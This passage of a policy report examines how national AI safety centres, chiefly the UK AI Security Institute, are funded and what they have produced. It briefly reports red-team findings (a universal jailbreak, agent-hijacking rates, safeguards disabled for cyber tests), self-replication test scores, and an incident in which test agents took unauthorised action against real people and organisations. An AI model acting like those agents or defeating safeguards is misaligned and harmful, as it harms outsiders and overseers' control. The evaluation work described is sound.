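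Some of the other comparisons are much less reliable. India's figure covers projects at universities that already employ the professors, whereas AISI has to pay its researchers' full salaries. India's project funding is also a small part of the IndiaAI Mission, which spends far more on computing. Japan and South Korea fund their institutes through larger host bodies, which can lend them staff and offices without the cost showing in the institutes' budgets. The American figure of $10 million was a ceiling for the institute's first year, and the $20 million is only what the House bill would authorise.

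Fixed-term funding is also a misleading guide to what a government will do later. Canada's five years of funding runs out around the end of the decade, when its institute will have staff and ongoing research that still need funding. A government that wants a lasting institution must eventually replace the launch money with a regular budget, usually after the original minister has left the post.

### Competitive grants

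AISI spends core funding on its own researchers and uses grants to pay for outside work. Its first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, covered AI's effects on society and on services such as health care and energy. The government promised £8.5 million for it at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, AISI opened the first phase with £4 million for about twenty projects, at up to £200,000 each. Applicants had to come from UK organisations but could bring in foreign partners. AISI ran the scheme with two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK. Proposals were due in late November 2024 and the first payments in February 2025.

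The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with £5 million and the same limit of £200,000. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* invited researchers and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world to apply. Eligible subjects included the misuse of AI, the protection of critical systems and human oversight of AI that acts on its own. AISI promised to announce the winners within twelve weeks. Opening the fund to foreign applicants, which the first scheme had not done, may have brought in better proposals, but it also meant that some of the money would build skills in other countries.

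The Challenge Fund gave priority to work that "would not be realised without this support". This is a test of additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened without the public money. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because applicants know their alternatives much better than reviewers and have a strong incentive to say they have none. A well-funded laboratory can also truthfully say that it would not have done this exact project without the grant, even if it would have done a very similar one. AISI could learn more by asking the applicants it narrowly rejected, a year or two later, whether they did the work anyway. Whether the grants brought new people into the field is a separate question from whether each project needed the money.

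Grants let a centre use knowledge that it would struggle to hire. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has little reason to employ a specialist in hospital software or electricity networks full time, but it can pay one to study how AI might fail in those systems. The sums have been modest. Before it moved to the Cabinet Office, AISI reported more than £15 million in grant funding, about a quarter of one year's core budget.

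The limit of £200,000 would probably pay for one experienced researcher and some computing for about two years. Competitions also take up losing applicants' time. If, for illustration, 200 teams each spent three weeks on a proposal and twenty won, the applicants together would have spent about thirteen working years on proposals, most of them unsuccessful. Longer and larger grants reduce that waste, but they leave the funder with fewer projects and a bigger loss when one fails.

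### Stage-gated funding

A funder can limit that loss by announcing a large sum and paying only part of it at first. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, has done this with two new laboratories for fundamental AI research. Neither is a safety centre, but a government could use the same terms for one.

UKRI originally planned a single £40 million laboratory, which the government announced in March 2026. In June UKRI said two laboratories would share up to £60 million from EPSRC. University College London leads the SOFAIR Lab, which will develop open-source AI that can run on widely available hardware. The University of Oxford leads the BOLD Lab, which will look for ways for AI to learn without vast central computing facilities.

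Each of the two laboratories initially receives about £8 million. UKRI scheduled an assessment for autumn 2026 to check for early progress and robust plans before confirming the rest. Up to £44 million, nearly three-quarters of the total, depends on that assessment. If one laboratory went badly from the start, UKRI would lose about £8 million on it instead of perhaps £30 million.

Reviewers can't judge much of the science so soon after the launch. In a few months a new laboratory can appoint managers, agree how its universities will work together and begin to recruit, but it is unlikely to have important results. The Nordic funders usually reviewed their centres after about five years, when they could judge the research itself but had already spent about half of the money. A funder that wants to guard against both poor management and weak research needs an early review for the first and a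 later one for the second.

Staged funding makes hiring harder. UKRI has set aside £2 million per laboratory for at least ten doctoral students, or up to £200,000 each. A British doctorate usually takes around four years, far longer than the first stage. If students start before the assessment, somebody has to guarantee the rest of their funding. If they wait, the laboratory loses a year's intake. Experienced researchers with other offers may hesitate to join a team that has secured only a quarter of its money.

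Stage-gate reviews can be too lenient or too strict. Once a minister has publicly praised a laboratory and a university has hired people for it, stopping the money would embarrass everybody, so the review may become a formality. A strict review gives the laboratory a reason to promise only what it is sure to deliver, which defeats the purpose of funding risky research. Some of a safety centre's most useful findings will also be unwelcome to a government or a company, so the people who decide on its next instalment should have nothing to gain from a reassuring result.

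### Pooled international funds

Several of the subjects that safety centres study are the same in every country, which gives governments a reason to fund that research together. AISI launched the Alignment Project, the largest pooled fund it leads, on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million (£15.9 million according to the Government of Canada).

The first backers were public bodies, companies and private donors. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* listed the Canadian AI Safety Institute, its partner CIFAR, UKRI, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British funder of high-risk research. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, and Anthropic joined from industry. The private donors included Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

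The project offered three kinds of support. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, five times the limit in AISI's earlier schemes. AWS promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors would consider putting venture capital into companies that work on alignment. If the £15.9 million launch total included the AWS credits, nearly a third of it was computing that only AWS could supply.

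By February 2026 the total had passed £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the new total and half of the increase since the launch. Microsoft and others supplied the rest. Australia's AI Safety Institute and several more private donors had also joined by then. At the same time, AISI made the first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries, and planned to open a second round that summer.

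The Canadian institute put C$1 million (roughly £550,000) into the pool through CIFAR, about 3% of the money at launch. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported that this contribution went to four projects, two at the University of Toronto and two at the University of Alberta. Each received C$165,000 for one year, plus computing resources and expert support. One of the Alberta projects, led by Bei Jiang, will try to estimate failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to find. For example, if a model fails once in a million uses, somebody who tests it 100,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

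Canada's money joined an international fund and then paid for researchers in Canada. This makes the spending easier for a minister to defend, and the Canadian teams gain mentors and computing that C$1 million would not have bought on its own. But if every country insisted on the same terms, the fund would become a set of national schemes with a common name, and a weak project in a generous country could win money ahead of a strong one elsewhere. The money Canada has promised would also not cover a second year for all four grants. The first year costs C$660,000, and a second, which CIFAR has left open, would bring the total to C$1.32 million.

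AISI leads the project with guidance from an advisory board, whose members in February 2026 included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser, Buck Shlegeris of the non-profit Redwood Research, and a scientist from Google DeepMind. Because AISI leads the project, contributors don't each have to pay to run their own competition, but the fund depends on AISI's staff and on contributors who can all leave at different times. A government may drop out after an election, or a company after a bad year. Several contributors also sell the products that alignment researchers study, so their money could affect which projects are chosen.

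#### Aid money and the African hub

Governments can also pool money for a centre in a poorer country. In 2025 the UK announced that the University of Cape Town would host an African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace. The hub is the twelfth laboratory in AI for Development, a British and Canadian aid programme, and the programme's second in South Africa, according to Engineering News' *UK backs new AI initiatives in Africa to promote safe, inclusive innovation*. It will train researchers and policymakers, publish its research openly and build tools that detect risks in several African languages.

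At the same time, the UK announced the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, a £2.75 million project to test whether AI tools improve people's lives in Africa and Asia. The British foreign ministry is paying £1 million of that. The project's money is separate from the hub's, so it does not indicate the size of the hub's budget.

Aid money pays for work that neither frontier developers nor the larger institutes have much reason to do. A model's safeguards may work in English but fail in isiZulu, and a company with few paying customers in that language may not check. The donors choose the country and the broad purpose, while the university employs the staff and does the research. Because the money comes from aid budgets, the hub has to show that its work benefits international development, which could make it harder to fund abstract research on how models behave.

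The hub's future depends on decisions by the UK and Canadian governments that may have nothing to do with AI. In February 2025, for example, the UK said it would cut its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. If the hub lost its grant in such a cut, the university would probably have to let the project staff go.

### In-kind contributions and the AI Biosecurity Lab

Companies have contributed to every large British scheme for AI safety research since 2025, though much of their contribution is not money. The biggest example so far is the AI Biosecurity Lab, to which the government is contributing £100 million. (A further £65 million, for monitoring diseases and developing treatments, belongs to the wider National AI Biosecurity Initiative.) The Cabinet Office's figure of up to £300 million for the lab includes commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and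 Anthropic.

OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models through a programme for biological defence. Anthropic has promised "up to" £100 million, a figure that covers credits, access to models and dedicated technical support. Calculating how much of that Anthropic has delivered will therefore require putting a price on access and on its engineers' time. The Cabinet Office did not say what period either offer covers.

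On paper the companies supply up to two-thirds of the lab's resources, or £200 million out of £300 million. Their real share is probably smaller. The price of using a model includes profit and a contribution to the cost of training it, whereas one more customer costs the company mainly electricity and time on its chips. Suppose that providing the support costs OpenAI and Anthropic 30% of its stated value. This percentage is an assumption for the sake of the example, and neither company has published such a figure. The £200 million would then cost them £60 million:

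- Real resources from the companies: 30% of £200 million = £60 million.
- Real resources in total: £100 million + £60 million = £160 million.
- The companies' share: £60 million ÷ £160 million = 37.5%.

The companies' share depends heavily on the assumed cost. It would be about 17% at a cost of 10%, and half at a cost of 50%. The cost is higher when chips are scarce, because a company that gives the lab computing time then has to turn away customers who would have paid full price.

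The credits' value to the lab also differs from their cost to the companies. If the lab would have spent £50 million of its own money on the same models, the credits save it £50 million. It can use the remaining £150 million of credits only for work it would not have paid for itself. The credits could be worth more than this suggests if cheap access leads the lab's scientists to try methods they would otherwise have ruled out.

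Cash gives the lab much more freedom than credits. With £1 million in cash, it can hire a virologist, equip a laboratory, pay a hospital for samples, buy time on a competitor's model or keep the money until next year. It can spend £1 million in credits only on the issuing company's products, at that company's prices and on its terms. This constrains a lab that aims to detect diseases and speed up vaccine development, since much of that work takes place at a bench or in a clinic. A lab with twice as much credit as cash may be tempted to choose research questions that suit the models.

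However, the companies can provide some things that cash might not buy. Developers often restrict what their models will do in biology, because the same knowledge can help someone make a weapon, and they decide whom to exempt. An engineer who helped build a model can also explain its odd behaviour faster than an outsider could work it out. For a centre that studies frontier models, exemptions and help from engineers may be worth more than the credits that come with them.

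In-kind support is also easy to withdraw and hard to replace. A company can retire a model, change its terms or let the credits expire, and a lab that has built its software around that model must then pay full price or start again with another. The AI Biosecurity Lab can reduce this risk by writing software that works with several companies' models and by keeping enough cash to pay for the ones it needs most. Google DeepMind's planned collaboration would help, as would the philanthropic donations the government hopes to attract, if they are in cash.

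## What the centres have produced

The centres' output is harder to judge than their funding, because they produce tests of models, research and tools, standards, and advice to ministers, which succeed in different ways. A test is useful if it is accurate, adds to what the developer already knew and is finished in time for somebody to act on it. Research and tools succeed if people outside the centre use them, standards if they change how companies work, and advice if it changes a decision.

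AISI has published far more than any other centre, so most of the evidence comes from it. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set it an unusual aim, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

### A test from agreement to publication

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from testing three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can watch an attack without putting real systems at risk.

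Such a test needs the developer's consent. AISI needed OpenAI's help to find out what the models could do with their cyber safeguards switched off, which mattered because a determined attacker may find a way round them. OpenAI also supplied GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. This kind of cooperation can stop at short notice. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that in September the White House asked frontier developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days.

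The next step is to design the test. AISI's early cyber evaluations adapted public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weakened system to find hidden text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use. The institute therefore began to build whole networks, with several operating systems and realistic connections between machines. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these networks, The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company.

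The AI Security Institute (AISI) built the Zero Energy network with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Designing, building and securing the network took five months. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the aim is to find out whether a model can discover and exploit a route through such a network by itself. A success is more impressive without a planted route, but until some model succeeds, a failure is harder to interpret because there may be no route to find.

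AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported the following results:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models worked without human help, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen that behaviour in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, so we can say with 95% confidence that it would break into this network at least 78% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 5%). Every attempt was on the same network, so the results don't give a success rate for others.

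The conditions also favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is therefore better evidence of how fast models have improved since April than of what a member of the public could do to a real company with the released product.

AISI published a summary and a technical report on GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. OpenAI had given it the highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", at launch, and AISI said its own results supported that rating. AISI may have told OpenAI this privately beforehand, but the public learned of it only after the model was available.

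An outside check on a company's rating is useful even when it reaches the same result. The test was less successful at keeping the government from being surprised. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The best models now solve Zero Energy every time, so AISI can use it to compare them only by time and cost, and will need a harder range for their successors.

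Tests can also do harm. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. The institute had given AI agents, models that can carry out computer tasks by themselves, open access to the internet and had switched off some of their safety filters. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and AISI disclosed it a week later. AISI deserves credit for the disclosure, but it had exposed outsiders to a risk they knew nothing about.

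### The Frontier AI Trends Report

For its first two years AISI shared its results mainly with government and the companies. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, was its first public overview. It drew on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023, in subjects including cyber security, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and AI's influence on people. Its main findings were:

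- In cyber security, models completed about half of the tasks suitable for an apprentice, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The length of task they could finish alone, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months.
- In chemistry and biology, the best models did better than experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions and at working out why a laboratory experiment had failed.
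- AISI's testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they examined, though the work was getting harder. For some kinds of dangerous request, one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier.
- Models' success in tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves to other computers rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI had no evidence of a model trying to do so unprompted.

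The report is valuable for its trends, which a business or a small country without early access to models can use to plan. It could not do this from a single test. But trends in AI go out of date quickly. A doubling every eight months means growth of about 2.8 times a year. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models were ahead of its earlier trends, so anyone who had planned on the December figure would already have been behind.

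AISI has since updated parts of the picture with separate studies, including several of named models. One, described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete an AISI attack simulation from start to finish. This suggested that the advance AISI had seen in Claude Mythos Preview was not limited to Anthropic.

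The US center has also published tests of named models. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as those using American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. The finding was useful to companies considering DeepSeek's open-weight models.

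### What developers did with the findings

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and ministers have made broad claims about its influence on companies. AISI says that close collaboration lets it support developers' "safety-related decisions". Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science ministry's annual report, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and had used that access to identify risks in advance (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). None of these statements includes an example of a specific change that a company made.

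The companies have given better evidence. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US center had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on its user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of a session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also credited AISI with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards, some of which led to engineering changes.

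Anthropic published a similar account that month. Testers from the two institutes had found, among other weaknesses, a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Anthropic said it responded by restructuring its safeguards, because patching that one method would have left the underlying weakness in place.

These accounts are fairly convincing because they describe specific faults in the companies' own products. But they are also good publicity, and the companies chose which cases to describe. Outsiders cannot tell how soon the companies' own testers would have found the same flaws.

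There is much less evidence that a centre's findings have delayed a release. In August 2026 OpenAI postponed its Astra model after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). This shows that test results can hold back a model, but OpenAI attributed its concern to "our preliminary evaluations", which it had judged against its own risk rules, and did not credit a government centre. AISI published its support for the rating almost four months later.

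In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work "invaluable" but found its influence insecure. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company's assessment of safety differs from the government's. The known fixes do not show whether companies would act in such a disagreement, because OpenAI and Anthropic had good commercial reasons to repair the flaws once they knew about them. Holding back a profitable model for three months at a centre's request would cost a company much more.

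### Harm that tests of a model can miss

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, criticised reliance on testing models in isolation. It concluded that such tests cannot establish that the products built on a model are safe, and that evaluators also need to study those products in use. Whether a model harms anyone depends partly on the instructions and tools a company adds to it, who uses it and what they use it for. A model that is harmless when drafting an advertisement might be dangerous when advising a patient about medicines.

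The government institutes have responded mainly by widening their research. AISI now studies how AI influences people. It also studies "societal resilience", meaning how well society copes as important services adopt AI. Its Trends Report included a survey in which a third of British participants said they had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous year. A partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, covers societal resilience as well as dangerous abilities and safeguards.

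AISI's study of political persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, measured how far almost 77,000 people's opinions moved when they talked to AI models about political issues. Changes to a model's later training and its instructions could affect its persuasiveness more than its size did, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Measuring persuasion required human participants, but people recruited for a study may pay more attention to a political chatbot than they would at home.

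Singapore has tested finished products more directly. In a 2025 pilot, a government-backed foundation paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist firms, which tested the products as customers or staff would use them. This work is slow because a hospital's assistant and a bank's need different tests.

The criticism matters more for some harms than for others. Someone planning a cyberattack can choose a model's tools and instructions, so testing the most the model can do is a reasonable guide to the danger. Such a test does not reliably show whether a chatbot will deepen a teenager's depression or a recruitment system will treat older applicants unfairly. AISI has only partly filled this gap in testing. When the government renamed it in February 2025, ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

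### Software and papers

Inspect, the evaluation software that AISI released in 2024, is the tool with the clearest record of outside use. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for presenting them to the model (including any tools the model may use) and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the test and keeps a log. Another team can repeat the test on a new model without rewriting the software, and can check the log if a score looks wrong.

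Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the US. They suggest it could become the industry's standard tool, which would lower costs for new testing firms. Nobody had to adopt it, so its spread is good evidence that it meets a need. The main drawback is that an error in the shared software can affect many laboratories' results at once.

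AISI's papers range from cyber security to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. One of the more widely used is *AgentHarm*, which AISI researchers wrote in 2024 with the security company Gray Swan AI and others. It contains 110 harmful tasks in eleven categories, such as fraud and harassment, and measures both whether an agent refuses them and whether it can complete them. *AgentHarm* found that leading models often complied even when no one tried to trick them. The developer xAI later reported results on the test for its Grok 4 model. A company's adoption of a test is probably a sign of more influence than a citation in another paper.

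### Standards and guidance

The US centre launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Agents create problems that ordinary chatbots do not. A bank that receives a payment request from an agent, for example, needs to know whose agent it is and whether that person has authorised the payment. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source methods for agents to communicate with other systems, and research into agents' security and identity. It also aims to strengthen American influence in international standards bodies.

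The center's early work included requests for comments from companies and researchers. Consultation is a normal start, but it will count as a success only if banks, software companies and others adopt the results. The center reportedly halted publication later in the year, which has made its progress harder to follow.

Japan's institute has concentrated on practical guidance, in keeping with its early decision to leave research and development to others. In September 2024 it published one guide on what to evaluate and another on red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The first lists ten subjects, including toxic output, privacy, fairness and robustness, and a company without safety specialists can use it as a checklist.

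In Singapore, much of the guidance comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, rather than the Digital Trust Centre. The agency issued a framework for generative AI in 2024 and another for AI agents in January 2026. In the second, it advises companies to limit what an agent can access and do, and to make specific people accountable for it. A country can evidently produce this kind of guidance without a centre of excellence if it has a capable agency.

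The EU's guidance carries more weight because a law backs it. In July 2025 independent experts gave the European Commission a code of practice for general-purpose models, which they had drafted in a process run by the AI Office. Developers who sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while Meta refused. Signing is a stronger form of adoption than downloading a guide, but it doesn't prove that a company has changed its practice.

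AISI came to this work later. In April 2026 Reuters reported that Britain planned to publish best practice on evaluation at a meeting of the institutes in July (*UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, went beyond testing to cover the controls companies need while developing a model. The institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" but hoped that agreed practices could later inform formal standards.

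### Advice and the letter to the Prime Minister

AISI's best-known advice is the four-page letter its directors sent to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. They warned that present safety methods have serious limits and said that "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". In a conclusion quoted by The Straits Times, they said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

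Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter on 30 November. On the same day, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. He also called for international agreement on four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
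- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. He gave AISI the job of publishing details of new international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

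The letter was at most part of the cause. In a speech at the United Nations in September, Burnham had promised to work towards standards, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. A cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, which he said AI had probably assisted, had taken services offline the week before the letter. AISI is more likely to have influenced the decision on the Cabinet committee, though its directors' earlier conversations with him may have mattered as much as the letter. The letter certainly gave him a technical authority to quote for a warning that might otherwise have sounded alarmist.

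The announcement did not include a legal power to make developers submit models for testing, one of the gaps the Commons committee had identified twelve days earlier. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so the system remains voluntary.

AISI's test results have also fed into warnings to businesses. In April, the month of AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote to business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models were becoming able to do work that once required rare expertise. After Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. The number of companies that improved their defences as a result would be a better measure of success than the number of letters, but it is much harder to find out.

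### Centres that have published little

Few other national centres have published tests of frontier models on a scale close to AISI's. The institutes in India, France and Canada appear to have published few of their own. India's has mostly announced university projects, the members of France's INESIA tend to publish under their own names, and Canada's has put much of its effort into research grants that will take years to produce results. Australia's institute is too new for a fair comparison. Those in Japan, Singapore and South Korea are better known for guidance and for their part in joint international tests.

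A centre that publishes little may still be active. AISI, for example, shared most of its early findings only in private. But outsiders cannot check private work, and researchers in other countries cannot build on it.

A wider comparison suggests that governments have found it easier to set up institutions than to do the technical work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reviews public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation, in checking compliance and in holding developers to account. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses. Because the review used only public information, a country that tests models in secret would look weaker than it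 is.

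## What earlier centre of excellence programmes did for research

AI safety centres are too new for anyone to measure what they have added to their countries' research. The best evidence on the funding model comes from older programmes, some dating from the 1990s, in medicine, physics, engineering and other sciences. Extra money there usually led to more papers and more junior researchers, but the evidence that it led to better research is much weaker. Part of the growth was probably offset by losses in groups that did not win funding.

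### How evaluators isolate a programme's effect

Funders of centres of excellence try to choose the best research groups, so selection bias will make the funded groups look better than the rest even if the funding has no effect.

Suppose a government funds the stronger half of its research groups. Before the programme, each strong group publishes 20 papers a year and each of the others publishes 10. Over the next five years the whole field grows, and every group would have published three more papers a year anyway. The money adds another two in the funded groups, which now publish 25 papers each while the others publish 13. An evaluator could measure the effect in several ways:

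- Funded groups against unfunded groups today: 25 − 13 = 12 papers.
- Funded groups before and after: 25 − 20 = 5 papers.
- Growth in the funded groups against growth in the unfunded groups: 5 − 3 = 2 papers, which is the true effect.

Economists call the last method difference-in-differences. It works only if both sets of groups would have grown by the same amount without the money, but strong groups often grow faster. If the funded groups would have added five papers anyway, the money had no effect, but the method would still show an effect of two papers.

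Evaluators try to avoid this by matching each funded group with an unfunded one of similar size, subject and past record, and checking whether the two were growing at the same pace before the money arrived. But matching can only use what somebody has measured, so it misses other things a selection panel may have noticed, such as a promising unpublished result or an unusually good leader.

Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers avoids most of this problem. If a panel ranks 100 proposals and the money runs out after the twentieth, the twentieth and twenty-first are probably very similar, so a later difference between those two applicants is likely to come from the grant. Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023), in *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, applied this method to the European Research Council, which gives large grants to individual researchers. According to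 IZA, they studied everyone who applied from 2007 to 2013 and followed their publications for up to nine years. They found no statistically significant effect on the quantity or quality of the winners' publications, so chance could explain the differences they saw.

That result doesn't prove the grants were useless. Researchers who almost win a European grant are often good enough to find money elsewhere, in which case the study compares two kinds of funding. The method also provides little evidence about the applicants at the top of the list. It needs many applicants near the cut-off, which few centre programmes have, so most evaluators of centres have had to use matching or a weaker method.

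### More papers, but not clearly better ones

Germany's Excellence Initiative shows how much the choice of method matters. From 2006, the federal and state governments held competitions for graduate schools, "clusters of excellence" on particular research themes, and "future concepts" (plans to develop a whole university). They allocated €1.9 billion in the first two rounds and €2.7 billion for 2012 to 2017.

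*Is the promotion of research reflected in bibliometric data?* reports that an international expert commission gave Germany's Excellence Initiative a "very positive" verdict in 2016. The papers produced by the programme's clusters seemed to support this. Times Higher Education's *Study shines light on success of Germany's Excellence Initiative* reported Möller's finding that more than a quarter of the clusters' papers were among the 10% most cited in the world, a better record than that of the Max Planck institutes, reputedly the country's strongest research centres. But Möller cautioned that it was unclear how far the funding had caused this.

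*An analysis of the Excellence Initiative and its effects on the funded* (Schubert, Frietsch and Rothengatter, 2017) applied several methods to the same 104 universities. The table gives the results for universities that won a "future concept", measured by the share of their papers that were among the most cited 10%.

| Comparison | Difference in the share of highly cited papers |
|---|---|
| Winners against universities with no money from the programme | +3.2 percentage points |
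| Winners after funding against the same universities before | +1.9 points |
| Winners against matched universities, 2011 | −0.1 points (not significant) |
| Winners against matched universities, 2013 | +1.1 points (not significant) |
| Each university against its own record, adjusted for size, spending and national trends | +0.4 points (not significant) |

Most of the apparent advantage disappears when similar universities are compared. Even this comparison may overstate the programme's effect, because the paired universities were similar in size, spending, student numbers and subjects but not necessarily in the past quality of their research. On the other hand, the 2013 comparison came only a year after the 2012 funding round, too soon for most research to be published. Schubert and colleagues did find some effect on quantity. Each additional cluster was associated with about 24 more papers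 a year, at universities that published nearly 800 on average.

Almost all of Germany's strongest universities won something, which leaves few good comparisons within the country. *Can Money Buy Scientific Leadership?* (Carayol and Maublanc, 2024) instead compares 18 German and French universities that won large awards around 2012 with 83 similar ones across Europe, adjusting for each university's other spending and for changes in each country's research system. The awards raised output by 7% to 13%, depending on the measure. A million euros led to about 22.5 more papers (roughly €44,000 per paper), 19 of which had a co-author abroad.

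Highly cited papers rose by about the same percentage as all papers, though this result was not statistically significant. The funding seems to have produced more research of the same quality as these universities' earlier work. That is a respectable return on public spending, but it falls short of the programmes' promise of universities that could compete with the best in the world.

Results also differ between fields. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* (Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær, 2016) summarises a study by Ida and Fukuzawa, who compared members of Japanese centres with a control group in eight fields. Publications rose significantly in four fields. Citations rose in three, including information sciences, and fell in mathematics and physics.

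The gains may be larger for groups that start further from the top. Langfeldt and colleagues compared how often other researchers cited the leaders of eleven Nordic centres before and during their grants, adjusting for field and year. All seven centres that started below three times the world average improved, but only one of the four that started above that level did. Citations to the leaders of a Danish quantum optics centre, one of the seven, rose from about 2.1 to 5.1 times the average.

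Chance could have produced some of this pattern. A group with an exceptional record has usually had some luck as well as talent, and is unlikely to be as lucky again. There were also only eleven centres and no control group, and a single famous paper can change a centre's result. But the pattern counts against the assumption that money achieves most when it goes to the groups that are already best.

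### How large a centre should be

The most detailed evidence on size comes from Denmark. Bloch and colleagues studied 57 centres that the Danish National Research Foundation funded between 1993 and 2011, mostly for ten years, and about 11,200 of their publications. On average, the centres' papers received about twice as many citations as is normal for their field, and 26% were among the most cited tenth. The study had no control group, and the centres were already doing very well at the start. In their first year, when most papers must have come from earlier work, 31% were among the most cited tenth.

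The comparison between larger and smaller centres is more informative. Citations rose with the size of the grant up to a point and then fell. The statistical model adjusts for a centre's recent performance and estimates the contribution of size, in millions of euros a year, as:

- 2.97 × size − 1.00 × size²

This curve peaks at 2.97 ÷ (2 × 1.00), or just under €1.5 million a year. A similar calculation for time gave a peak after 6.7 years, but that estimate is weak because the data were also consistent with time having no effect. When Bloch and colleagues used the share of highly cited papers instead of average citations, neither size nor time made a significant difference.

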